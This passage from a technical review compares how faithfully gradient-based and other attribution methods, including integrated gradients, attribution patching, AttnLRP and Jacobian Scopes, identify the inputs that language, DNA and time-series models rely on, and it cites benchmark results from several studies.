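
comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the top words),

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(top words only).

One approach averages comprehensiveness and sufficiency over the top 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness, because removing its top words hurts the prediction, and low sufficiency, because the top words alone almost preserve it. Some researchers instead define sufficiency so that higher is better.

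A ranking can do well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness, or the reverse. In the max example, suppose x_1 is the top half of the input. Keeping only x_1 preserves the output, which is the best possible sufficiency, but removing only x_1 changes nothing, which is the worst possible comprehensiveness. For the product x_1·x_2, sufficiency is the worst possible and comprehensiveness the best. Rounding also matters for short texts. In a ten-word sentence, the top 5 per cent and the top 10 per cent are both a single word, so the top position counts twice in the average.

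People can also skip gradients and search directly for the set of words with the best comprehensiveness or sufficiency score. Hase and colleagues tried several such searches, and only one consistently beat trying random sets with the same amount of computing.

### Damaged inputs and the choice of filler

A text with a fifth of its words missing is unlike anything in the training data, so a common objection is that nobody can tell whether the output changed because information was missing or because the input looked strange. Hase and colleagues consider this argument too weak. For a given trained model, the cause is not in doubt, since replacing the words changed the output.

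Their own objection is that the result depends on things people don't expect it to. Suppose BERT learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and someone tests it by masking the word. Every masked input is then the same lone mask token, which never occurred in the classifier's training data, so the output for it depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings. Models from two training runs may have learned exactly the same thing about "good" and both give it a 0.95 probability of being positive. If the lone mask token gets 0.50 in one run and 0.90 in the other, the measured effect of "good" is 0.45 in the first and 0.05 in the second.

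Hase and colleagues propose also training the model on damaged texts, by adding a copy of each training example that keeps the original label but only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the words. Accuracy on normal texts fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, and the models became much more robust to missing words. This seems the right remedy for someone about to train a classifier. For a model already in use, it has the same drawback as input-cell attention in recurrent networks, because the test then applies to the retrained model rather than the one in use. It is also far less practical for a large language model than for a sentiment classifier.

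Hase and colleagues compared deleting words, replacing them with a vector of zeros or the mask token, hiding them from the attention mechanism, and averaging over plausible replacements. Some methods produced less unusual inputs than others, but none helped as much as the extra training.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, develop the idea of averaging over replacements for models that write text. They compare the probability of the model's response r, given the full prompt, with its probability when the token at one position is unknown:

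score = log [ P(r | full prompt) / Σ_v P(r | prompt with v at that position) · P(v | rest of the prompt) ].

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary, and likely tokens count for more than unlikely ones. A GPT-type model predicts a token only from the words before it, so Shilpika and colleagues use Bayes' rule to take the later words into account.

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the response "Paris" has a probability of 0.90. If "France" has a 20% probability given the rest of the prompt, and "Paris" has an average probability of 0.01 when another word replaces "France", then the average probability of "Paris" across all words that could fill that position is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.188. The score of "France" is ln(0.90/0.188) = 1.57. The word "of" is almost certain given the words around it, so the corresponding average is close to 0.90 and its score is close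 to 0, although deleting "of" would damage the sentence.

This baseline has a clearer meaning than a vector of zeros, and it requires no retraining. But a word that is predictable from its context scores near zero even if the model relied on it, much like either input in the max example. Computing the sum exactly also requires running the model once for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Shilpika and colleagues tried the method on eight models but only seven prompts, too few to show how it compares with other fillers.

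### Scores that keep more of the text

Some measures use the scores as probabilities instead of cutting the ranking at a fixed percentage. Soft sufficiency keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, replaces the embeddings of the other words with zeros, and measures how close the model's output stays to the original. Soft comprehensiveness removes words with those probabilities instead.

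*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* identifies a flaw in this. The expected number of words kept is the sum of the scores, so a method with larger scores keeps more of the text. The table shows results for a Llama model on film reviews. Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method, combines gradients and attention weights.

| Method | Expected number of words kept | Soft sufficiency (higher is better) |
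|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |

Random scores contain no information about the model, but they beat integrated gradients by almost half, presumably because they keep more than four times as many words.

The correction raises every score to the same power α, chosen so that the average score equals a fixed value π. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 average 0.45. If π is 0.6, then α is 0.5, which changes the scores to 0.9 and 0.3. The ranking of the words stays the same, and every method now keeps the same expected share of the text. The evaluation repeats this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarises the results as the area under the curve.

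After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency of all methods on both models tested, as they should. No method was clearly best. On soft comprehensiveness, Grad-ELLM had the highest average on both models, but random scores matched or beat three of the eight other methods on each model.

The correction also showed that the methods did better than random scores only when π was above about 0.5. With less text, the model may lack the context it needs for the task, or the methods may rank the wrong words highest. The paper does not establish which explanation is right. Either way, the test offers little support for the highest few positions in a heatmap, which are the ones people read. The test also sets embeddings to zero, so the objection about unfamiliar inputs still applies.

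### Testing every mutation in DNA

DNA models largely avoid the problem of finding a filler, because replacing one base with another always gives a valid sequence. A mutation scan replaces each base with each of the three alternatives and records the change in the model's output. For a region of 1,000 bases this takes 3,000 runs, and testing every pair of mutations would take about 4.5 million.

Phuycharoen, Zarrineh and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering tissue-specific binding features from differential deep learning*, score each base by summing the changes in output from its three possible mutations. Apart from a constant factor, this sum directly measures what the corrected gradient for DNA estimates. However, opposite changes cancel in the sum, so if one mutation raises the output by 0.5 and another lowers it by 0.5, the base scores zero unless the third mutation has an effect.

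Phuycharoen and colleagues also saw the problem from the max example in practice. Many DNA networks slide a pattern detector along the sequence and pass on only its highest value. If a motif occurs twice, breaking one copy barely changes that maximum, so a mutation scan misses both copies. Passing on the average as well as the maximum seemed to reduce the problem in their simplest networks. This changes the model, so it doesn't help explain an existing one.

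They tested the scores against laboratory measurements that the networks had never seen. MEIS proteins bind to DNA in several tissues of the mouse embryo, and another protein, HOXA2, strengthens that binding in two of the three tissues studied. They trained networks on MEIS data alone to recognise regions where MEIS binds less in the tissue without HOXA2. They then compared the location of the highest-scoring stretch in each region with the measurements of HOXA2 binding.

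The mutation scan matched or beat integrated gradients at finding HOXA2 sites, particularly in deeper networks. Gradient × input was generally worse. For integrated gradients, averaging over ten real DNA regions as baselines consistently worked better than using a baseline of zeros. Getting the scores to add up to the output within 5% took up to 512 steps, but 16 steps found the sites almost as well. When Phuycharoen and colleagues retrained their most stable type of network ten times, integrated gradients gave slightly more consistent locations than the scan (0.80 against 0.74, where 1 means identical).

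The agreement with the laboratory data is good evidence for mutation scans on this kind of task, because methods with badly wrong scores would be unlikely to find binding sites for HOXA2, a protein absent from the training data. However, the laboratory data show only where HOXA2 binds, and the network could have used other clues. Phuycharoen and colleagues warn that a valid sequence can still be unfamiliar to the model, so the training data must be large enough for the model to handle new mutations.

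### Replacing a vector inside the model

No replacement for input text is equally safe, but a similar check works on the vectors inside a model. Activation patching replaces the value of a component, such as one neuron at one position, with its value on a different prompt. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses a prompt that names Barcelona and asks for the country, and a reference prompt that names Beijing. The procedure has three steps.

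1. Run the model on the reference prompt and store the component's value, h′.
2. Run the model on the original prompt, but overwrite the component's value h with h′.
3. Subtract the new value of the target from the original one.

If replacing a neuron's value on the Barcelona prompt with its value on the Beijing prompt greatly lowers the probability of "Spain", the neuron carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. This replacement has an advantage over setting the neuron to zero, because each component only takes values that occur on real text. The combination of values can still be one that doesn't occur on real text, since one component comes from the Beijing prompt and all the others from the Barcelona prompt.

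Exact patching needs one run for every component. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla for a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron once per position. Attribution patching replaces the exact effect with

effect ≈ g·(h − h′),

where g is the gradient of the target at h. This is the estimate from the word swap, applied inside the model. Two forward passes and one backward pass give it for every component at once.

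Kramár and colleagues recommend using these estimates to draw up a shortlist of components and then patching each one exactly. Exact patching reveals any component on the list whose estimate was too high. A component whose estimate is too low is left off the shortlist, so they also looked for causes of such misses and identified two.

The gradient can underestimate the effect of changing the input when attention is saturated. Suppose an attention component chooses between two tokens with match scores of 8 and 0, so the favoured token gets 99.97% of the weight. The reference prompt would lower that token's score to 0 and its weight to 50%. But at a score of 8, the slope of the weight is only about 0.0003, so the gradient predicts a change of 0.003 instead of 0.5. Recomputing the attention weights exactly, and using the gradient only from there on, fixes this. Doing so for all components of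 this kind together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

A component can influence the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects can nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% gives 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true total. To reduce this error, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates, which takes an extra backward pass per layer.

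In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, recomputing the attention weights fixed most of the cases where the estimate had missed an important attention component. Blocking layers corrected the rankings of three important neurons that the ordinary estimate had ranked far too low. Two of them had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as the explanation predicts. The third had no direct effect, so its effects must have cancelled in some other way. Blocking layers helped less when effects were averaged over many prompts, because they seldom cancel in the same way on every prompt.

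### How large are the errors?

Kramár and colleagues tested whether attribution patching finds the right components, but not whether it accurately estimates the sizes of their effects. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, checked these estimates in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error varied from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects.

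They trace most of the error to the way later layers respond to the change, and estimate it with a second derivative. With δ = h − h′ and H for the matrix of second derivatives, the corrected estimate is

effect ≈ g·δ − ½·δᵀHδ.

For an output of h² with h = 1 and h′ = 0, the gradient is 2, so the ordinary estimate is 2. The second derivative is also 2, and the corrected estimate is 2 − 1 = 1, which is exact. Computing the correction for a component takes only one extra backward pass.

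The correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations. In the remaining one, which used a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, it overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%. Dividing the change into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%. In GPT-2, one attention head that should have ranked seventh had ranked 27th because attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th.

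A large correction relative to the ordinary estimate also warns that the estimate may be inaccurate. In the same Pythia model, a cutoff of 0.3 for this ratio caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large.

Errors on factual recall remained at 32–64% even with five steps, and integrated gradients with ten points did no better. This is odd because, when only one component changes, completeness means that integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows. Yet on the difficult Pythia task, the error was no lower with 35 points than with ten. Something other than curvature probably contributes to these figures, so they may overstate the error caused by using gradients.

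### Integrated gradients in the MIB benchmark

Mueller and colleagues compared methods by the circuits they find. A circuit is a set of components and connections that is supposed to reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring connections, gives everything else its values from a changed prompt, and measures how far the result departs from the full model. It repeats this for ten circuit sizes and combines the results into one number, where 0 is best. These are some of the scores:

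| Task and model | Attribution patching | With integrated gradients | Exact patching | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a name, GPT-2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Choosing a name, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.22 | – | 0.74 |

The integrated-gradients version averages the gradient over five points between the changed prompt and the original. With only one point, as Arora and colleagues note, it uses the gradient at the changed prompt, whereas ordinary attribution patching uses the gradient at the original. For the output h², the two estimates are 0 and 2 respectively, while the true effect is 1.

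Mueller and colleagues conclude that attribution patching with integrated gradients performs best on average, but its lead is small. Over the eleven combinations of task and language model in their main comparison, it averages 0.068, compared with 0.075 for ordinary attribution patching (lower is better). Without the second row of the table, ordinary attribution patching would be slightly ahead.

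Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen, perhaps partly because it is so slow that Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples. They also point out that it measures the effect of changing each connection alone, while a circuit test changes many together. If two connections can substitute for each other, each looks unimportant when changed alone, like the two inputs of the max function. A gradient estimate can therefore lead to a better circuit than the exact effects it approximates.

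Zhang and Wang found rank correlations (Kendall's τ) of 0.35 to 0.72 between attribution patching and exact patching, depending on the model and task, which means the two methods ordered roughly 68% to 86% of component pairs the same way. That is good enough for shortlisting components but not for trusting a component's exact rank. It is also weaker agreement than people who work with these methods often report. They say that gradient scores, especially integrated gradients, look almost the same as the effects of removing each component, except where attention is saturated.

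Kramár and colleagues are also less confident about gradients for large changes, such as replacing the output of a whole layer, and suggest measuring the effect of patching directly in such cases. Swapping a word changes the entire vector at its position, so the same caution applies to a heatmap. Testing every word directly is feasible because a text has far fewer words than a model has neurons. Testing one replacement for each word in a 20-word sentence takes 21 forward passes, including one for the original sentence.

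## How often do these methods find what the model used?

A word swap checks a single heatmap. To judge a whole method, researchers need many texts for which they already know what the model used, and nobody knows that for ordinary text. They can train a model to rely on words they inserted, or choose sentences in which grammar makes one word decisive. If they can do neither, they can remove the top-ranked words and measure how much worse the model performs.

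### Words that decide the label

In the film review with "eastwood", gradient × input and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for randomly masked texts, both ranked that token lowest. The gradient norm ranked it highest, and integrated gradients ranked it in the middle. To find out which kind of map to trust, Bastings and colleagues trained BERT and LSTM classifiers on texts with planted clues.

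They started from three collections of English texts with two labels: short film reviews, film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments that were either toxic or not. They then made each collection 20% larger by adding copies of its texts, with special tokens inserted at random places and labels set by a rule. Under the simplest rule, the token #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1. A harder rule makes these tokens count only if another special token is present. Under the third rule, both #0 and #1 appear, and the first one sets the label.

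On new texts whose labels followed a rule, the models that had learned the rules were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained only on the original collections were right 50% of the time. Only the inserted tokens in those texts indicated the label, so the models that had learned the rules must have used them.

The table shows precision, the share of the inserted tokens that a method ranked at the top. Only the top position counts for the one-token rule, and the top two positions count for the two-token rules. The ranges cover the three collections.

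| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Mean of the gradient | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
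| LIME, 3,000 masked texts | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

On BERT, the gradient norm, the simplest method in the table, beat every other method on the two-token rules. Only the mean and some integrated gradients settings did worse there than gradient × input, but on the LSTM gradient × input found the single token every time. Both versions of integrated gradients in the table used logits as targets. The version that used the mask token as its baseline ranged from 0.47 to 0.99 on BERT.

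The failures of gradient × input on BERT look like sign errors. In the long reviews, which had roughly 240 tokens, it ranked the single planted token first 59% of the time, but the token's average rank was 106. That average would have been about 50 if the misses had been spread evenly over each text, and about 100 if they had all been at the very bottom. So gradient × input usually gave the decisive token a large score, but often with the wrong sign, as evidence against the label that the token produced. Sorting by absolute value would probably have found many of these tokens.

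Normalisation could explain the random signs. BERT normalises the vector at each position before its first layer, which should leave gradient × input close to zero, and a number that small can easily have the wrong sign. This would also explain why integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave the same precision as gradient × input in all nine combinations of text and rule, with 100 or 1,000 steps. If only the direction of each vector matters, all the gradients on the path from zero are multiples of the gradient at the input, so averaging them does not change the ranking. Bastings and colleagues reported the match but did not test this explanation.

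### What a planted rule leaves hidden

The LSTM's gradient norm had a precision of almost exactly 0.50 on most of the two-token rules. A method gets 0.50 by finding one of the two tokens every time and missing the other. A developer who saw #0 highlighted, for example, would conclude that #0 decides the label, when it matters only if another token is also present. Gradient × input had the same problem in the long reviews, where its precision on the LSTM dropped from 1.00 for the single token to 0.35 for the token in context.

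Even a perfect result shows only part of the rule. BERT's gradient norm highlights #0 and #1 in either order, so the heatmap shows the developer which tokens matter but not that their order decides the label. More generally, Bastings and colleagues note that saliency shows neither the model's logic nor how parts of the input interact.

The results come from one trained copy of each model and a single run. The planted tokens were new to the vocabulary and completely determined the label. Real shortcuts are less clear-cut. For example, BERT classifiers trained on film reviews learn to ignore most of the text when it contains a rating such as "7 / 10", but the tokens in that rating are common words that compete with other evidence. The precision figures are therefore probably higher than they would be on real text.

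This study is still a good reason to prefer the gradient norm for BERT classifiers. Results for GPT-type models have been quite different.

### The right moment but the wrong variable

In a time series, one position often holds several measured variables, such as a patient's pulse, temperature and blood pressure. Unlike the features in a word's embedding, each variable has its own entry in the input, so a saliency method can score it separately. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, tested whether these scores identify the right variables.

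"Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions" extended an earlier LSTM test by the same researchers, in which a block of raised or lowered values separates two classes. The new sequences had 50 time steps and 50 variables. In some versions the block moved from sample to sample, in some fewer than 5% of the values were informative, and in others the classes differed only in the block's position. Combining the versions with seven kinds of background signal gave 70 datasets. The researchers tested ten saliency methods on LSTMs, transformers and temporal convolutional networks, which slide pattern detectors along the sequence. They reported results only for models with an accuracy above 95%.

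Artificial data also solve the problem of what to put in place of a removed value. Ismail and colleagues used fresh background noise of the kind the model had seen in training, so altered sequences were as typical of the training data as intact ones.

Most methods found the right time steps, but within those steps they gave high scores to almost every variable, including those that contained only noise. The results depended heavily on the type of network and little on the choice of method. On LSTMs, removing any method's highest-ranked values lowered accuracy about as fast as removing random values.

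Ismail and colleagues got much better maps when they arranged the same values differently. The maps picked out the right variables when a convolutional network received the whole table as an image. They also did so when a temporal network received images of handwritten digits as a series of 784 single values instead of 28 steps with 28 values each. The problem therefore arises when several variables share a time step, though Ismail and colleagues describe the mathematical reason as an open question.

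### Scoring time steps and variables separately

Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, can be added to any saliency method. It works as follows.

1. Compute the ordinary saliency map for the sequence.
2. Set all variables at one time step to zero, compute the map again and add up the absolute changes over the whole map. The total is the relevance of that time step. Repeat this for every step.
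3. For each step whose relevance is above a threshold, do the same with one variable at a time.
4. Multiply the relevance of the step by the relevance of the variable.

If a step has a relevance of 4 and two of its variables have relevances of 3 and 0.2, the variables' final scores are 12 and 0.8, even if they had the same colour in the original map.

The calculation measures changes in the map rather than in the model's output, which is slightly odd. In a linear model the gradient is the same for every input, so rescaling a plain gradient map would give every variable a score of zero. Rescaling did help with the networks in the study, which are far from linear. For plain gradients on the temporal convolutional network, the area under the precision–recall curve rose from 0.331 to 0.399 when the informative block stayed in place and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved.

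The procedure improves the maps, but they still highlight many wrong variables. SmoothGrad maps hardly improved, perhaps because their noise also changes between maps. The procedure is also slow. A sequence with 50 steps and 50 variables can take up to 2,550 extra maps, although a faster version that scores steps and variables independently needs only 100.

### Finding the subject of a verb

For language models, grammar can indicate which word the model used, without planting a signal or retraining the model. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, used about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences in which a noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and its verb. After "The letters from the bank", for example, a model that relied on the nearest noun would continue with "is", so a model that prefers "are" has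 probably used "letters". They kept only the sentences that the model got right, applied each method to the difference between the two verbs' logits, and checked whether it ranked the subject near the top.

Besides the gradient norm and gradient × input, they tested three methods that divide the output among the tokens. The first is layer-wise relevance propagation with attention weights held constant. The second, AttnLRP, passes part of the score back through those weights. The third, ALTI-Logit, splits the final vector into the amounts that each layer added, then traces only the amounts from attention, not those from the MLP blocks, back to individual tokens.

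The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 88.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
| Attention weights constant | 68.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| Gradient norm | 77.5 | 57.9 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| Gradient × input | 29.2 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
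| Random scores | 8.0 | 27.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

On BERT, the gradient norm did as well as any other method, which matches the results with planted tokens. On the Llama models, it was barely better than chance. Gradient × input was weak on every model.

AttnLRP's success on Llama is the most useful result here because the method needs no more information than a gradient does. Arras and colleagues prove that AttnLRP equals gradient × input after a few changes to the backward pass, such as halving the gradient at products. On Llama-3.2 1B, those changes raised the success rate from 36.5% to 88.4%. An ordinary backward pass therefore has the information needed to find the evidence, but the standard way of combining the gradients obscures it.

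Some misses may not be mistakes, because the model may have used another word that marks the plural, such as "these". The GPT-2 and Llama models received only the text before the verb, typically eight or nine tokens, which is why random scores do so well.

The answer key can be wrong too. In a similar test in 2023, Ferrando and colleagues marked the first subject in each sentence as the correct answer, even when the verb belonged to a different subject. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 in their test on the small GPT-2 model, where 1 means the subject always ranks first. With corrected answers, Arras and colleagues measured 0.81.

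The study left out integrated gradients and SmoothGrad because both have settings, such as the baseline or the amount of noise, that a developer can't tune without knowing the right answer. This is a fair objection, but it means the study doesn't show how well sensible default settings would have worked.

### Three questions about the output

In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu and colleagues test integrated gradients and their own score, the length of v·J_t, on recent language models. They compute their score for three output directions v, each corresponding to a different question.

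Semantic Scope is the gradient norm for one word's logit, and it ranks tokens by how much they could change that logit. Fisher Scope ranks tokens by how much they could change the probabilities of all possible next words taken together, and Temperature Scope ranks them by how much they could change the model's confidence.

The direction for Fisher Scope comes from the matrix

F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W,

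where W has one row per token in the vocabulary and p lists their probabilities. The direction v is the leading eigenvector of F, along which a small step in y changes the probabilities most. The case of two possible tokens, with probabilities p_1 and p_2, makes this concrete. The matrix then becomes

F = p_1·p_2·(w_1 − w_2)(w_1 − w_2)ᵀ,

and its leading eigenvector points along w_1 − w_2. This is the direction of the contrastive target, the difference between the two logits. With more tokens, v is still a weighted contrast whose weights add up to zero, so Fisher Scope amounts to a contrast that the mathematics chooses instead of the user.

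On Llama-3.2 1B, the leading eigenvector's direction accounted for about 37% of the total sensitivity on average, but including as many as 255 more directions improved the results only slightly.

The choice of what to explain matters most when several continuations are reasonable. Liu and colleagues had Llama-3.2 3B translate lines from Dante. For the Italian word "mondo", which the model confidently translated as "world", Fisher Scope highlighted only that word. For a phrase with many possible translations, it highlighted several words of the original. A map for a single logit would have explained only one of those translations. When the smaller model continued a chaotic series of numbers, Temperature Scope highlighted earlier stretches that looked like the last few values, which suggests that the model was copying from similar episodes. These examples are plausible, but nobody knew in advance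 which parts of the input the model used.

### Integrated gradients against gradient × input

In a more systematic test, Liu and colleagues ran six open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on 1,000 stories whose last word depends on the whole passage and 1,000 German sentences with English translations. They computed the AOPC for the correct next token, replacing removed tokens with zero vectors. The table gives the drop in log-probability, so higher is better. Removing random tokens gave drops between 0.18 and 0.42.

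| Model | Stories, gradient × input | Stories, integrated gradients | Translation, gradient × input | Translation, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 1.12 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.72 | 1.71 | 1.35 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 1.56 | 0.69 | 1.36 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.70 | 1.50 | 1.17 | 1.34 |

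Integrated gradients did clearly better in one of the twelve cases and clearly worse in six. In the other five, the two methods were within 0.01 of each other. Integrated gradients used 20 points on the path, the bottom of the range Sundararajan and colleagues found sufficient, so more points might have helped. But its baseline and the test's filler were both the zero vector, which should have given it an advantage.

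Integrated gradients' one clear win, on translation with Gemma-3 4B, depended on using zeros as the filler. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a padding token instead, the two methods scored almost the same, with 0.42 for integrated gradients and 0.43 for gradient × input. With the padding token, integrated gradients was clearly better in none of the twelve cases and clearly worse in four.

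Liu and colleagues also use "gradient × input" in a slightly different sense. They multiply the gradient and the embedding entry by entry and take the length of the result, while the usual score is the sum of the entries. With an embedding of (4, 3) and a gradient of (3, −4), the products are 12 and −12. Their sum is 0 but their length is about 17, so the same position could rank last by one definition and first by the other. Liu and colleagues also take the length for integrated gradients, which removes the signs and, with them, completeness. In all twelve cases, their gradient × input was within 0.11 of Semantic Scope, the plain gradient norm. The table is therefore best read as comparing integrated gradients without signs to something close to a gradient norm.

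The best of the three new scores, the Scopes, beat the better of the two older methods by a statistically significant margin in ten of the twelve cases. One of the remaining cases was unclear and the other was a loss. But Liu and colleagues picked the best method from each group on the same texts they used for the comparison, which favours the Scopes a little because there were three of them to pick from and only two older methods. Many of the margins were also small, such as 1.32 against 1.28 for stories on Llama-3.2 1B.

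Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope did so well without using the correct next word, which is more surprising because the test measures that word's probability. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that move the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on. Another possible reason is that Fisher Scope cancels the part shared by all logits, which doesn't affect any probability, while a single logit includes it.

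### The opposite result on Llama-3.1

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in which integrated gradients did well ahead of gradient × input. This comparison also used zero vectors as the filler, but its measure covers comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The table shows the probability of the correct answer when only the top-ranked tokens are left, minus its probability when those tokens are removed, combined over different numbers of tokens.

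| Method | Recalling facts | Reading a passage | Judging film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Plain gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient × input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Average attention weights | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

The plain gradient was close to random in all three tasks. Integrated gradients beat gradient × input in every task, but average attention weights, which many researchers had abandoned as explanations, beat both. Following the whole path from embedding to output therefore doesn't guarantee a better ranking. These results don't settle the older argument about attention, because a token can be important to keep for reasons that have little to do with its meaning.

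Jantsch and colleagues propose Layer-wise Target Propagation, a method related to AttnLRP. It starts with the correct token's row of the final matrix and passes this vector backwards through the layers, using the attention weights and neuron activations from the forward pass. Where several values together produce a result, it divides the vector among them using weights that add up to 1. Each input position receives its own version of the vector, and the dot product of that version with the position's embedding is the position's score.

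The method's lead comes mostly from results on texts reduced to their top-ranked tokens. When the only measure is the damage from removing the top tokens, last-layer attention weights did slightly better on facts, and average attention did slightly better on reading. The film reviews are also a weak test for most methods. Replacing randomly chosen words with zeros still left the correct answer with an average probability of 84%, and removing the tokens that the plain gradient ranked highest gave the same figure. An independent comparison would be stronger evidence than one by the method's designers, especially because the method has tunable weights.

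### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between models, which appear even within a single study. Arras and colleagues used the same task and measure throughout, but the gradient norm's score fell from 77.5% on BERT-base to 27.5% on Llama-3.2 3B. They could not explain the differences between model families, since most of the components are similar. A result for one architecture is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both are transformers.

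How a gradient is reduced to one number can matter just as much. In the planted-token study, the L2 norm and the mean were computed from identical BERT gradient vectors, but the L2 norm found the single planted token 99% of the time and the mean found it 41% of the time. Bastings and colleagues believe this explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used the mean, found only 12–13% of the planted tokens in a similar experiment.

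The choice of baseline has a comparable effect on integrated gradients, and the best baseline can depend on the length of the review. For the single token on BERT, padding gave a precision of 0.79 in the short reviews and 0.28 in the long ones, while the mask token gave 0.71 and 0.99.

The same scores from the same model can do well on one measure and badly on another. On toxic comments, the LSTM's gradient norm ranked the single planted token first only 37% of the time, but the token's average rank was 2. Someone who checks the top three positions would call that a success. Arras and colleagues also tried a measure that requires a positive score for the subject and no positive score for any other token. By this measure, AttnLRP scored 38% of the tokens correctly on Llama-3.2 1B, compared with 50% for random scores, although it was by far the best method at placing the subject in the top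 two. The measure fails because other words can legitimately push the model towards the right verb.

None of this fully explains the sharpest conflict, which is between two results on Llama-3.2 1B. Arras and colleagues found that the gradient norm located the subject hardly more often than random scores did. Liu and colleagues found a drop of 1.30 for the gradient norm in the removal test on stories, five times the drop for random tokens.

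The first token could account for both findings. It is an attention sink, so it can have a large gradient regardless of the text. In the grammar test, it would take one of only two places and displace the subject. In the removal test, replacing it with zeros would disturb the whole model and count as a success for the method that ranked it first. The results on Llama-3.1 fit this explanation, because Jantsch and colleagues never removed the special markers at the start of the input, and the plain gradient performed close to random. But their model was larger and their texts were different, so this evidence is only suggestive. Repeating the removal test without ever removing the first token would show how much of the gradient norm's success depends on it.
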